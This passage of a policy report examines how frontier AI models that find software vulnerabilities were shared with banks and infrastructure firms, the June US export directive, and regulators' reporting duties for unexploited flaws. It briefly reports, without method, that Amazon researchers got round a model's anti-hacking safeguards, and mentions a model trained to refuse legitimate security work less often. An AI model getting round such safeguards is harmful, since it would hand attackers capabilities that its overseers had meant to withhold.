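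Neither side announced a date for the briefing. When Reuters asked, a spokesperson said only that the FSB welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms, according to KFGO, a US radio station. If the briefing went ahead as planned, the FSB probably heard about general capabilities. There is no public evidence that it was told about specific flaws.

### June: a wider circle, then none at all

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many are software vendors whose code others depend on.

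Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, but Crisanto and colleagues repeat a list from the *Financial Times*. It includes the New York Stock Exchange, Samsung, NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks. That means Swift joined eight weeks after JPMorgan, although a serious flaw at Swift could affect more banks than a flaw at any single bank. None of the eight designated US systems is on the published list, though some may be among the unnamed members.

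The expansion stopped ten days after it became public. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a launch partner, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

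Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It objected strongly, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it turned up as minor and already known. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic did not respond seriously.

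Anthropic said that its other models would stay available, which, read literally, includes the older Mythos Preview, but the ESRB described Glasswing as effectively halted. New partners also had to pass Anthropic's security checks before starting, so some of the 150 had probably never used any Mythos model by 12 June.

Two weeks later Lutnick granted an exemption for Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Crisanto and colleagues say they included government agencies, banks and infrastructure providers. The exemption covered the foreign employees of these organisations but not foreign organisations. A Canadian working for an approved New York bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while a bank in Toronto could not.

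Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* reports that John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies. European officials also told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

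The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about bypasses. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's other partners, domestic and international. An update the next day said access to both models was restored, but didn't mention those partners separately. The approved US organisations had gone without Mythos 5 for 14 days, and everyone else for at least 18.

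The interruption lasted only two or three weeks, but it could happen again because it is still unsettled whether the government had the power to order it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had also told industry that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. A bank outside the United States that builds its patching around such a model has to plan for losing it overnight.

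### Choosing organisations or checking identities

Anthropic gave a model only to organisations it had chosen, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. OpenAI also ran a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies users' identities. Verified defenders use much the same model as everyone else but get fewer refusals when they do authorised security work, while the blocks on harmful use remain.

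OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that secure critical infrastructure. It trained the model to refuse legitimate security tasks less often, and said it did not intend the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In principle, an identity check suits a small bank better than selection by Anthropic, because its security team can apply even if the bank isn't important enough to be picked. In practice, access may be more limited, since American Banker calls the scheme invite-only. Identity checks also can't establish what somebody will do with the answers. Attackers can use the public version too, where the safeguards are the main protection.

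In tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was only somewhat ahead of GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, so restricting access to Mythos Preview probably delayed attackers a little, but by less than the publicity suggested.

The two approaches moved closer together in June, and by then both companies were letting the US government influence who got access first. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale but kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners, and planned to extend Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations through a verification programme. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

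Google had no comparable programme by July, when the ESRB named only Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had announced models with these capabilities and restricted access to them. Google was a customer and a distributor. It was one of Glasswing's launch partners, and its cloud service was one of the ways other partners could use Mythos Preview.

### Did a small first circle make sense?

The argument for starting with a small group is strongest when the group is made up of software makers. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so each extra user adds some risk of theft, misuse or a leaked finding. Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers can protect far more people than they employ. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a savings bank that has never heard of Mythos gets the same patch as JPMorgan. Giving software makers most of the limited places was therefore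 sensible.

This argument doesn't explain why a bank was included, since JPMorgan's repairs to its own programs protect JPMorgan, not other banks. The best reason for including one large bank is that it runs products from many suppliers, so it can find flaws in them and warn their other users. But the nondisclosure agreement ruled out those warnings until mid-May, so for six weeks the rest of the sector had a better-protected competitor and got very little in return.

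Six weeks was a large part of the head start. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open source models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Counting from April, that would make Mythos Preview's abilities available to anyone, without safeguards, between August and November. Anthropic estimated in June that many other AI companies would have such models within six to twelve months. If the shorter estimates were right, an organisation that joined in June had lost about two months of a window that might last only four.

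Community banks, worried about protecting themselves, had complained that large banks got an early look. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to help community banks obtain security tools, including frontier models, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. The order also set up the clearinghouse that opened in July as Gold Eagle. The Independent Community Bankers of America, the community banks' trade association, welcomed the order.

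Using the model may help these banks less than they hope. A small bank typically buys its main systems, so it cannot scan or repair much of the code. It gains more if its suppliers have access and promptly tell it what they find. Anthropic's choice of many vendors in June probably did more for small banks than a place in the programme would have. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports a related comment that day from David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said that information about these models should reach more companies, with guardrails. Sharing findings about flaws that already have a patch reveals little that is secret, so it could have started in April.

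There is less evidence that early access gave some banks an advantage over their rivals. A bank with early access could spend less on emergency repairs and tell clients that it is safer, but nobody has shown that JPMorgan won business this way. It is also unclear how many of its rivals had the same access, because Anthropic did not name most of the first 50 organisations. JPMorgan's commercial ties with Anthropic raise a separate question about how Anthropic picks its partners.

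The gap between countries is harder to defend. A bank in a country without access still gets Microsoft's patches, but nobody there can use the best model to examine local payment systems or banking software that foreign partners have no reason to scan. Early access went mainly to US institutions, according to the ESRB, and the later expansion did not reach every EU member state. The countries that Crisanto and colleagues list as joining in June include seven of the EU's 27 members and none in Africa or Latin America.

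The ESRB fears that this could become permanent, since most developers of such models are in the United States or China and their governments can restrict exports. It adds that weak defences could make investors doubt the EU's financial system, raising funding costs and sending business elsewhere. US officials worried that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. That is a reason to vet partners individually, but it does not justify cutting off every foreign bank, as the June directive did, especially when those banks exchange payments with American ones every day. In his August letter, Bailey asked authorities to support the safe release of these models "on a global basis".

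## Must a bank report a flaw that nobody has exploited?

A bank usually does not have to tell its supervisor about a serious vulnerability if nothing suggests that anyone has exploited it. The main reporting rules in the United States and the European Union require a report only after something has gone wrong, such as an intrusion, an outage or a theft of data. Britain has a broader duty and China a much broader one, though China's falls on software makers. A few American clearing houses and payment systems also face broader rules than the banks that use them.

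This reporting gap mattered less when serious flaws were rarely found. Now that AI models find vulnerabilities by the thousand, supervisors can count on hearing about only the few that attackers exploit.

### The 36-hour rule

The main US rule for banks comes from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Banks have had to comply since May 2022. The official text, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, 2021), requires a bank to notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after it determines that a "notification incident" has occurred. The rule applies to community banks as well as large ones (OCC, *Computer-Security Incident Notification*, 2021).

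The definition requires a computer-security incident, meaning an occurrence that actually harms an information system or the information in it. The incident must also have materially disrupted the bank, or be reasonably likely to. Disruption counts if it affects services to a material share of customers, a business line whose failure would cause the bank a material loss, or operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

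The words "reasonably likely" apply only to the second layer. The first layer requires actual harm, so a bank doesn't have to report even a dangerous flaw if nobody has exploited it. If malware is already on the bank's network and threatens its main business, the bank has to report it before anything stops working. When a commenter asked about near misses, the agencies answered that a near miss counts only if it does actual harm.

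The agencies chose this limit deliberately. Their January 2021 proposal covered "actual or potential harm" and any incident that "could" disrupt a bank. Many commenters objected that banks would have to track and report many possible problems, most of which they could fix without help. One commenter wanted the rule to cover serious harm that was not yet imminent, but the agencies sided with the majority. Even the proposal might not have covered an unexploited flaw, since a mistake that has sat in a program for ten years is hardly an "occurrence". The point was at least arguable then, but the final rule leaves almost no room for that argument.

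The cause of the harm doesn't matter. The agencies' examples include a failed system upgrade that locks out customers and staff. A bank therefore has to report if a hurried patch breaks its service, but it doesn't have to report a flaw that it leaves unpatched and nobody has exploited.

Suppliers have a separate duty to notify banks rather than the regulator. A company that provides certain banking services must warn each affected bank as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. This duty also applies only if the incident has caused actual harm.

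A bank can contact its regulator about an unexploited flaw even when the rules don't require it. The agencies encourage banks to get in touch when in doubt, and say they generally do not expect to take supervisory action over a mistaken report. Banks may still hesitate to disclose a weakness to a regulator that can later penalise them for not fixing it.

### Investors, New York and the US cyber agency

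Companies listed in the United States must report serious incidents to investors on a public form, the 8-K. Under Item 1.05 of that form, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, a company has four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) describes a narrow exception for cases where disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

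The SEC's reporting trigger is broader than the banking agencies' but still excludes a flaw that nobody has exploited. A cybersecurity incident is an unauthorised occurrence on a company's systems, or conducted through them, that "jeopardizes" the systems or their data. The SEC uses a separate term, cybersecurity threat, for a potential occurrence that could lead to an incident, according to a summary on JD Supra, and a threat alone does not require an 8-K. This may change if the finder works on a live system without permission, because that is an unauthorised occurrence even if the finder means well. The company would then have to consider whether it was material.

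This is just as well, because an 8-K is public, and one that described an unpatched flaw would show attackers where to look. Even after an attack, a company may omit technical details about potential vulnerabilities if publishing them would interfere with the repair, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies*.

Banks want the requirement repealed. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, opened a review of company disclosure rules to comment, and five trade groups wrote to the SEC on 10 April 2026. They argue in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that banks already report confidentially to supervisors and that older rules on material information cover serious incidents. If the SEC keeps the related annual disclosures, they ask it to align its definition of an incident with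 the 36-hour rule. The groups have an interest in fewer filings, but their point about confidentiality is sound, because investors and supervisors need different information and only supervisors can safely receive the technical details.

Firms licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services must notify it within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred. These firms include state-chartered banks, many foreign banks' branches and insurers, but not national banks. Since an amendment in November 2023, the term "cybersecurity incident" has covered three situations: an event that the firm must also report to another authority, an event reasonably likely to materially harm the firm's normal operations, and ransomware in a material part of its systems. All three begin with an act or attempt to get into, disrupt or misuse a system, so a failed attack can count but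 a flaw without an attack cannot. Each April, firms must also either certify that they materially complied with the department's cybersecurity rules or acknowledge where they did not. Those rules require timely repair of vulnerabilities, so the department may learn from this filing that a firm has not repaired flaws on time, but not which flaws are still open.

The fourth US rule is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022 and required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the detailed rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and sent a final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have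 to report incidents to CISA. Afterwards, covered organisations will have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident has happened, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom.

The draft has not been published, according to the law firm Wiley in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. CISA's town halls in June offered hints about possible changes, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. But CISA cannot extend the rule to unexploited flaws, because the act excludes events that imminently threaten a system without actually jeopardising it.

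### Payment systems and clearing houses

The 36-hour rule does not cover the eight designated US systems, which answer to their lead supervisors under other rules.

The four under the SEC must notify it immediately of disruptions and intrusions, and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange and ICE Clear Credit answer to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which requires reports of a wider range of events. OCC quotes the commission's rule as covering a malfunction, a security incident or a "targeted threat" that creates a significant likelihood of material impairment. Under that wording, a clearing house would probably not have to report a serious flaw alone, but probably would if it also had signs that a particular group planned to use the flaw, even if its systems were untouched.

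The Federal Reserve Board supervises CHIPS and CLS Bank. In 2021 it had no specific notification rule for them and relied on their practice of telling supervisors promptly. A rule added in 2024 requires them to notify the Board immediately of an actual or likely disruption to critical services, or of unauthorised entry to the systems behind those services. The wording also appears to cover a weakness that could allow such entry, which would make this the US financial rule that comes closest to covering an unexploited flaw. The rule applies only to these two organisations, but the failure of either would have effects almost everywhere.

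### The European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to EU banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must report major technology incidents to their national authority, which passes reports from the largest banks to the European Central Bank. The deadlines come in stages:

1. A first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A firm that only later realises that the incident is major has four hours from then.
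2. An intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification.
3. A final report within a month of the intermediate one.

An incident must be an unplanned event that compromises systems and harms data or services. It usually counts as major if it affects critical services and passes two of several thresholds, such as more than two hours of downtime or more than 10% of the affected service's clients. A successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss does not need to pass a second threshold.

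The act makes it optional to report dangers that have not yet caused harm. A firm may notify its authority of a "significant cyber threat", one that could lead to a major incident, if it thinks the threat matters to the financial system, its clients or other users of the service. The criteria for significance include how likely the threat is to materialise, which depends partly on exploitable weaknesses in the firm's systems and on attackers' abilities. A severe unpatched flaw in payment software could well qualify, especially now that a model can write an exploit so quickly. But if a significant threat may affect clients, the firm must tell them about any protective measures they could take.

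A different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers companies that make software and connected devices sold in the EU. The EU set the reporting duties in Article 14 of the act to begin on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through one platform to a national cyber response team and the EU agency ENISA at the same time. The maker must also tell affected users.

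The act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An AI company's demonstration on its own copy of the software doesn't meet that definition. Anyone, including the software's maker, may report other vulnerabilities voluntarily.

Lawmakers limited the duty to actively exploited flaws after a long dispute. While the law was in draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that even this limited duty would give many government bodies a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or misuse. Extending the duty to every serious flaw would have made that list far longer. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed the national team that receives a report to delay passing it on in exceptional cases.

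### Britain's open-ended duty

In the UK, a bank may have to report a flaw before anyone exploits it. The Financial Conduct Authority's rules require firms to notify it immediately of certain serious matters that have occurred, may have occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future. These include anything that could affect a firm's ability to provide adequate services and cause serious detriment to a customer, and anything that could have serious financial consequences for the UK financial system or other firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority has a similar rule for banks. Both regulators also expect firms to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told.

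The rules don't mention vulnerabilities, but their forward-looking wording covers them. Under the FCA's guidance, firms should weigh how probable an event is and how severe the outcome would be. A bank would not have to report a flaw in an internal staff directory, but it plausibly would have to report one in the system that carries a large bank's payments if no patch were available. The more easily AI can turn flaws into exploits, the higher the probability of exploitation a bank has to assume.

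The weakness of the British approach is that two careful banks could read the same duty differently. In December 2024 the two regulators proposed more detailed incident rules, with a first report due within 24 hours of a firm deciding that an incident met a threshold. Those proposals concern incidents, so they do not settle when an unexploited flaw is serious enough to report.

### China's two-day rule

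China has gone furthest in requiring reports of unexploited flaws. Since 1 September 2021, its regulations on security vulnerabilities in network products have required a maker that learns of a vulnerability in its product to report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report must include the product, the version, the technical nature of the flaw and its likely effects. The duty applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw, and whether or not a patch exists.

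The same regulations prohibit finders from publishing details before a patch is available, unless they have arranged it with the maker and the authorities have assessed it. Finders also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, apart from the product's maker. Organisations that run the software, such as banks, must check for flaws and fix them, but the duty to report within two days applies to makers.

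The best-known case came within three months. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to log their activity. This followed the ordinary standards of coordinated disclosure, since Apache maintains Log4j. The ministry said it learned of the flaw from other security organisations on 9 December, 15 days after Apache did, as the news was spreading around the world. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months. The company said it had not recognised at first how serious the flaw was.

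Alibaba had found the flaw but had not made the software, so the two-day rule did not obviously apply to it. The ministry still punished Alibaba, by withdrawing a partnership rather than fining it. A Chinese company with a good AI model would be unwise to rely on the rule covering only software makers.

A reporting duty lets a government hear of flaws early enough to warn its own banks and ministries, but the government can also use those flaws to attack others. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft said a rise in zero-day attacks by China-based groups was likely linked to the first year of China's reporting rule. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and it has an interest in the matter because its products are often the target. A 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso added some support by tracing how reports reach bodies connected with China's intelligence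 service. Western governments also keep some zero-days for their own use, so a similar duty elsewhere would raise the same suspicion.

### One flaw, forty banks

In a hypothetical example, an AI company's model finds a serious flaw in a payments package that 40 banks run on their own servers: 20 in the United States, 15 in the EU and five in Britain. One commercial software company makes the package and sells it in all three places. The table shows what must be reported in three versions of the example.

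- **Unexploited:** the AI company has told the maker, there is no patch yet, and nobody has attacked.
- **Exploited at one bank:** an intruder uses the flaw to read customers' payment records and stops that bank's payments for six hours.
- **Bad patch:** there is no attacker, but the maker's patch crashes the package and stops payments for six hours at ten banks.

| Rule | Unexploited | Exploited at one bank | Bad patch |
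|---|---|---|---|
| US 36-hour rule | No report | The attacked bank, within 36 hours of its determination | Each bank with a widespread outage, on the same clock |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | No filing | The attacked bank, if listed and the incident is material: four business days from that decision | Probably none, as nobody did anything unauthorised |
| New York | No report | The attacked bank, if the state licenses it: 72 hours | Probably none, as there was no act against the system |
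| CIRCIA, once in force | No report | Probably the attacked bank: 72 hours | Probably none |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Voluntary notice | The attacked bank: 4 and 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | Each bank that passes the thresholds, in the same stages |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Voluntary notice | The maker: 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | The maker, only if the faulty patch weakens the product's security |
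| UK notification rules | Immediate notice if the bank judges the danger serious enough | The attacked bank, immediately | Each bank with a serious outage, immediately |
| China, if the maker sells there | The maker, within two days | The maker, within two days | Nothing further for the outage under this rule |

If nobody has exploited the flaw, the 35 American and EU banks are not legally required to report it, and the five British banks must judge whether to do so. A supervisor in Washington or Frankfurt might not know before the first attack that the package was flawed or how many banks ran it.

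Once one bank has been attacked, the other 39 are still running the same vulnerable software, but outside Britain only the attacked bank has to report. A British bank that hasn't been attacked may also have to, because the attack elsewhere makes it much harder to judge the danger remote. The legal duty most likely to get a warning to all 39 is the software maker's. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The act cannot compel it to warn customers outside the EU, but it would be strange to warn only those inside.

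Reporting deadlines also differ widely. Suppose the attacked bank notices trouble at 9:00 on a Monday and concludes at 15:00 that the incident is serious. An EU bank's first report is due by 19:00 that day, while an American bank has until 3:00 on Wednesday. If the American bank is listed and decides on Wednesday that the incident is material, it must tell investors by the following Tuesday. Because personal data is involved, European data protection law adds a 72-hour deadline. An international bank may have to meet several of these deadlines while its engineers are still working out what the intruder did.

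Supervisors would learn the most from the bad patch, where up to ten banks would report even though there was no attacker. The reports would show supervisors which banks run the package, but they needed that information before the patch came out.

The reporting duty is less clear when a bank switches the package off as a precaution, and it could apply in the United States but not in the EU. Under the American rule, the loss of service probably counts because the cause is irrelevant. One commenter asked the agencies to exclude scheduled outages expressly, but the final definition contains no such exclusion. The EU act covers only unplanned incidents, so a deliberate shutdown might not count.

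### Should a bare flaw be reportable?

The objection that prevailed in 2021 has become stronger. If a model found 30 serious flaws a month in software that the 40 banks share, a universal duty to report would produce 1,200 reports a month, most of them duplicates. Each bank would probably have to assign the reports to someone who should be installing the patches. The supervisor would also end up holding a large collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

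One argument for reporting an unexploited flaw is that the agencies said they adopted the 36-hour rule to get "early awareness" of threats, so that they could react before a problem became systemic. When many banks share the same software, a report after the first attack may no longer be early, because attacks on the others could follow within hours.

A narrower duty would meet most of the objection. It could fall on the software's maker and apply only to severe flaws with no patch, in software that supports critical services at many firms. A supervisor would learn more from one report by the maker, with a list of its customers, than from 40 separate reports by banks that know only about themselves. The EU's definition of a significant cyber threat comes close to the right test, and making notice of such threats compulsory for a small class of flaws would be a modest change. A duty on the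 maker would not work for open source components, whose maintainers usually don't know which banks use them.

### Does the AI company have to tell anyone?

A bank generally does not have to report such a flaw. The 36-hour rule binds banks and their service providers. An AI company that sells certain services to a bank could count as a provider, but it would have to warn the bank only about disruptions to its own service, not about a flaw its model found in another company's product. The SEC's rule covers incidents on a company's own systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers a manufacturer's own products.

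Laws written for AI companies do not cover unexploited flaws either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model that knocked out a payment system during a test might trigger a report. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws require a report only when the model, or somebody using it, has caused harm or a serious danger of it. A model that finds a flaw in a payments package, for a company that then handles the discovery responsibly, is working as its developer intended, so neither law requires a report.

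The AI company in the example therefore has no legal duty under these rules to tell a supervisor, or even the package's maker. It tells the maker because that is customary in computer security. It may also voluntarily report the flaw to Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse. A contract can create a duty, for instance if a bank hires the company to examine its systems and requires prompt notice of any findings. The company owes that duty to the bank, which is as free to stay silent as before.

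Britain comes closest to an exception. Critical third parties that the Treasury has designated must be open with the regulators and disclose anything about themselves that the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. Google Cloud is one of them, and Google also develops frontier models, but a flaw that Google's model found in another company's payments software would not clearly relate to Google Cloud. The Treasury had not designated Anthropic or OpenAI by mid-November.

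## What do supervisors do once they know of an unfixed weakness?

Supervisors learn of many unexploited flaws even though most rules don't require banks to report them. Examiners read internal audits, some banks report flaws voluntarily, and several authorities order simulated attacks on the firms they oversee. The bank then writes a repair plan and the supervisor checks its progress, mostly in private. The public seldom hears of the flaw unless an attacker or a journalist finds it first.

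### Attacks that supervisors order

The closest precedent for an AI company finding a weakness in a large bank is threat-led penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a bank's live systems as a criminal gang or foreign state would. British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The ECB published a similar EU framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018.

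The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has since required firms selected by authorities to undergo such tests at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which cover systemically important banks, central counterparties, securities depositories, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year. An authority can excuse a firm whose size or risks don't justify a test.

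A CBEST test runs as follows, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

1. The regulator writes to the firm to request a test, and the firm has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. A firm can also ask for a test, and a regulator can request one after an incident.
2. The firm appoints a small control group of senior staff. Nobody else in the firm knows about the test, including the security team whose reactions it will measure.
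3. The regulator names the business services to test, such as payments. The firm proposes the systems behind them, and the two sides agree what the testers will try to do, for instance alter data or stop a service.
4. The firm hires two kinds of specialist, both accredited by the Bank of England. One studies who might attack the firm and how, and the other carries out the attack.
5. The testers plan and carry out the attack, usually giving the regulator and the control group weekly updates. The control group can halt the test if it threatens to cause damage. The whole testing phase, from planning to the review of the results, takes about 14 weeks.
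6. The testers normally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. The firm, the testers and the regulator discuss it, and the firm drafts a repair plan.
7. The regulator comments on the plan, and the parties agree a final version. Supervisors then track the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer.

Before the firm gives the regulator its test report, it must remove personal details, network addresses, server names and the commands that the testers typed. This leaves much less for a thief to work with if the regulator's copy is stolen. The regulator can still learn that the testers reached the payment system, what kind of weakness they used, and how the firm will close it. To stop firms from using this rule to hide embarrassing results, the regulators also supply contract clauses that forbid unnecessary redaction and let regulators demand drafts.

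Firms do not pass or fail these tests, because the Bank of England and its partners want them to be candid. A firm that expected a penalty for every weakness might steer the testers away from its worst systems. The testers must report any attempt to do this to the regulator.

The EU's rules are similar but set firmer deadlines. The testers' attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers report within four weeks of its end, and the bank's defenders within ten. Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For every finding, the plan must give the root cause, the remedy, the expected completion date and the staff responsible. It must also set out the risk of leaving the weakness unfixed and, where relevant, the risk of fixing it. A bank that needs three months to patch an old system can therefore argue for that time in its plan.

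For the euro area's largest banks, the ECB orders the test, and a test manager from the ECB or a national authority oversees it. The bank's everyday supervisors assess the findings and the repair plan afterwards, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The Commission's rules strongly encourage authorities to keep the two jobs separate during a test. The bank then receives an attestation, which certifies that the test followed the rules but not that the bank is secure.

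### Secrecy and independence in the tests

The tests are secret because defenders who knew about the attack would be more alert than usual, making the bank look more secure than it is, and because attackers could later use the findings to break in. Everyone involved therefore refers to the bank by a code name, and the testers must not disclose the results without authority.

The ECB's guide also covers a case much like an AI company's urgent discovery. If testers find a flaw that puts the bank in imminent danger, the control group must immediately tell the people who can fix it, and discuss the next steps with the test manager. The group should be fully open about the flaw while revealing as little as possible about the test.

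Testers must be competent and free of conflicts of interest. Under the Commission's rules, an outside testing firm needs at least five references, insurance against its own negligence, a manager with five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Staff who gather the threat intelligence may not at the same time defend the bank or provide it with other services that create a conflict. Some firms may use their own employees as testers if the authority approves, but they must use outsiders for every third test. The large banks that the ECB supervises must always use outsiders.

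These rules assume that the finder is a person who can supply a CV and references. An accredited tester could use a frontier model as a tool, but the model could not be accredited on those terms. An AI company that scans a bank's code at the bank's request is outside the scheme, so the conflict rules do not automatically apply to it.

Speed is a larger problem. A CBEST test takes nine to twelve months and the repairs at least another six, so a weakness can remain open for more than a year after the regulator's first letter. That is tolerable for judging how well a bank defends itself, but far too slow for a single severe flaw that a model could turn into an exploit within a day. A bank could adopt the useful parts of the precedent in a few days, namely the small circle of people who know, the stripped-down report to the supervisor and the written repair plan.

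Few firms take part in CBEST testing each year. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the testers succeeded with 469 attack tactics, or about 36 per firm. Most of the weaknesses were ordinary, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. If well-funded firms still have these problems, a model that finds unusual new flaws adds to an existing backlog of simple repairs.

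### What a bank may not repeat

American supervisors rely more on examinations than on staged attacks. An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a private written finding that the bank has to correct. If the bank does not comply, the agency can issue a formal order, which it normally publishes and can combine with a fine.

Examination reports, ratings and letters of this kind are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the agency, even when the bank has a copy. The bank may show them to its directors and staff and, on certain conditions, to its outside lawyers and auditors. It may not pass them to another bank, a software supplier or an AI company without permission, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. These rules are meant to let banks speak frankly to examiners without fear that competitors or worried depositors will read the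 result.

The restriction covers the supervisor's findings, not what the bank learns on its own. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, documents that a bank prepares for its own business purposes are not confidential supervisory information. A bank that uses its own scanner to find a flaw can tell the software's maker or another bank. It could not forward an examiner's letter about the same flaw, and its lawyers would want to be sure the warning didn't reveal the letter's contents.

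In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to let examiners issue matters requiring attention only for violations of banking law and for imprudent practices that had harmed a bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The agencies wanted examiners to stop pursuing paperwork problems. But the proposed test would make it harder to press a bank about a single unpatched flaw, because the examiner would have to connect the flaw to serious financial harm before anyone had exploited it.

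### Firms that knew and did not act

First American, a US title insurer, is the clearest case of a firm that found its own flaw and left it open. In December 2018 its penetration test showed that anyone with a link to one customer document could view others by changing a number in the address. The flaw exposed hundreds of millions of documents, some with bank account and Social Security numbers. Staff graded it as low risk and looked at only ten of the exposed documents. The flaw stayed open until 24 May 2019, when the journalist Brian Krebs wrote about it.

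New York's Department of Financial Services charged the company in July 2020, in the first case under its cybersecurity rules, and settled in November 2023 for $1 million. The SEC had settled its own case, on different grounds, in June 2021 for $487,616. Senior executives had made public statements about the exposure without knowing that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier, and the SEC penalised the company for lacking a system that would have told them.

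The two penalties totaled less than $1.5 million, for a company with annual revenue of several billion dollars, and the second came almost five years after the test. Few banks would fear penalties of that size, but they should worry more that both authorities treated the internal test report as evidence against the firm. A bank that runs an AI model over its code will create thousands of dated reports like it.

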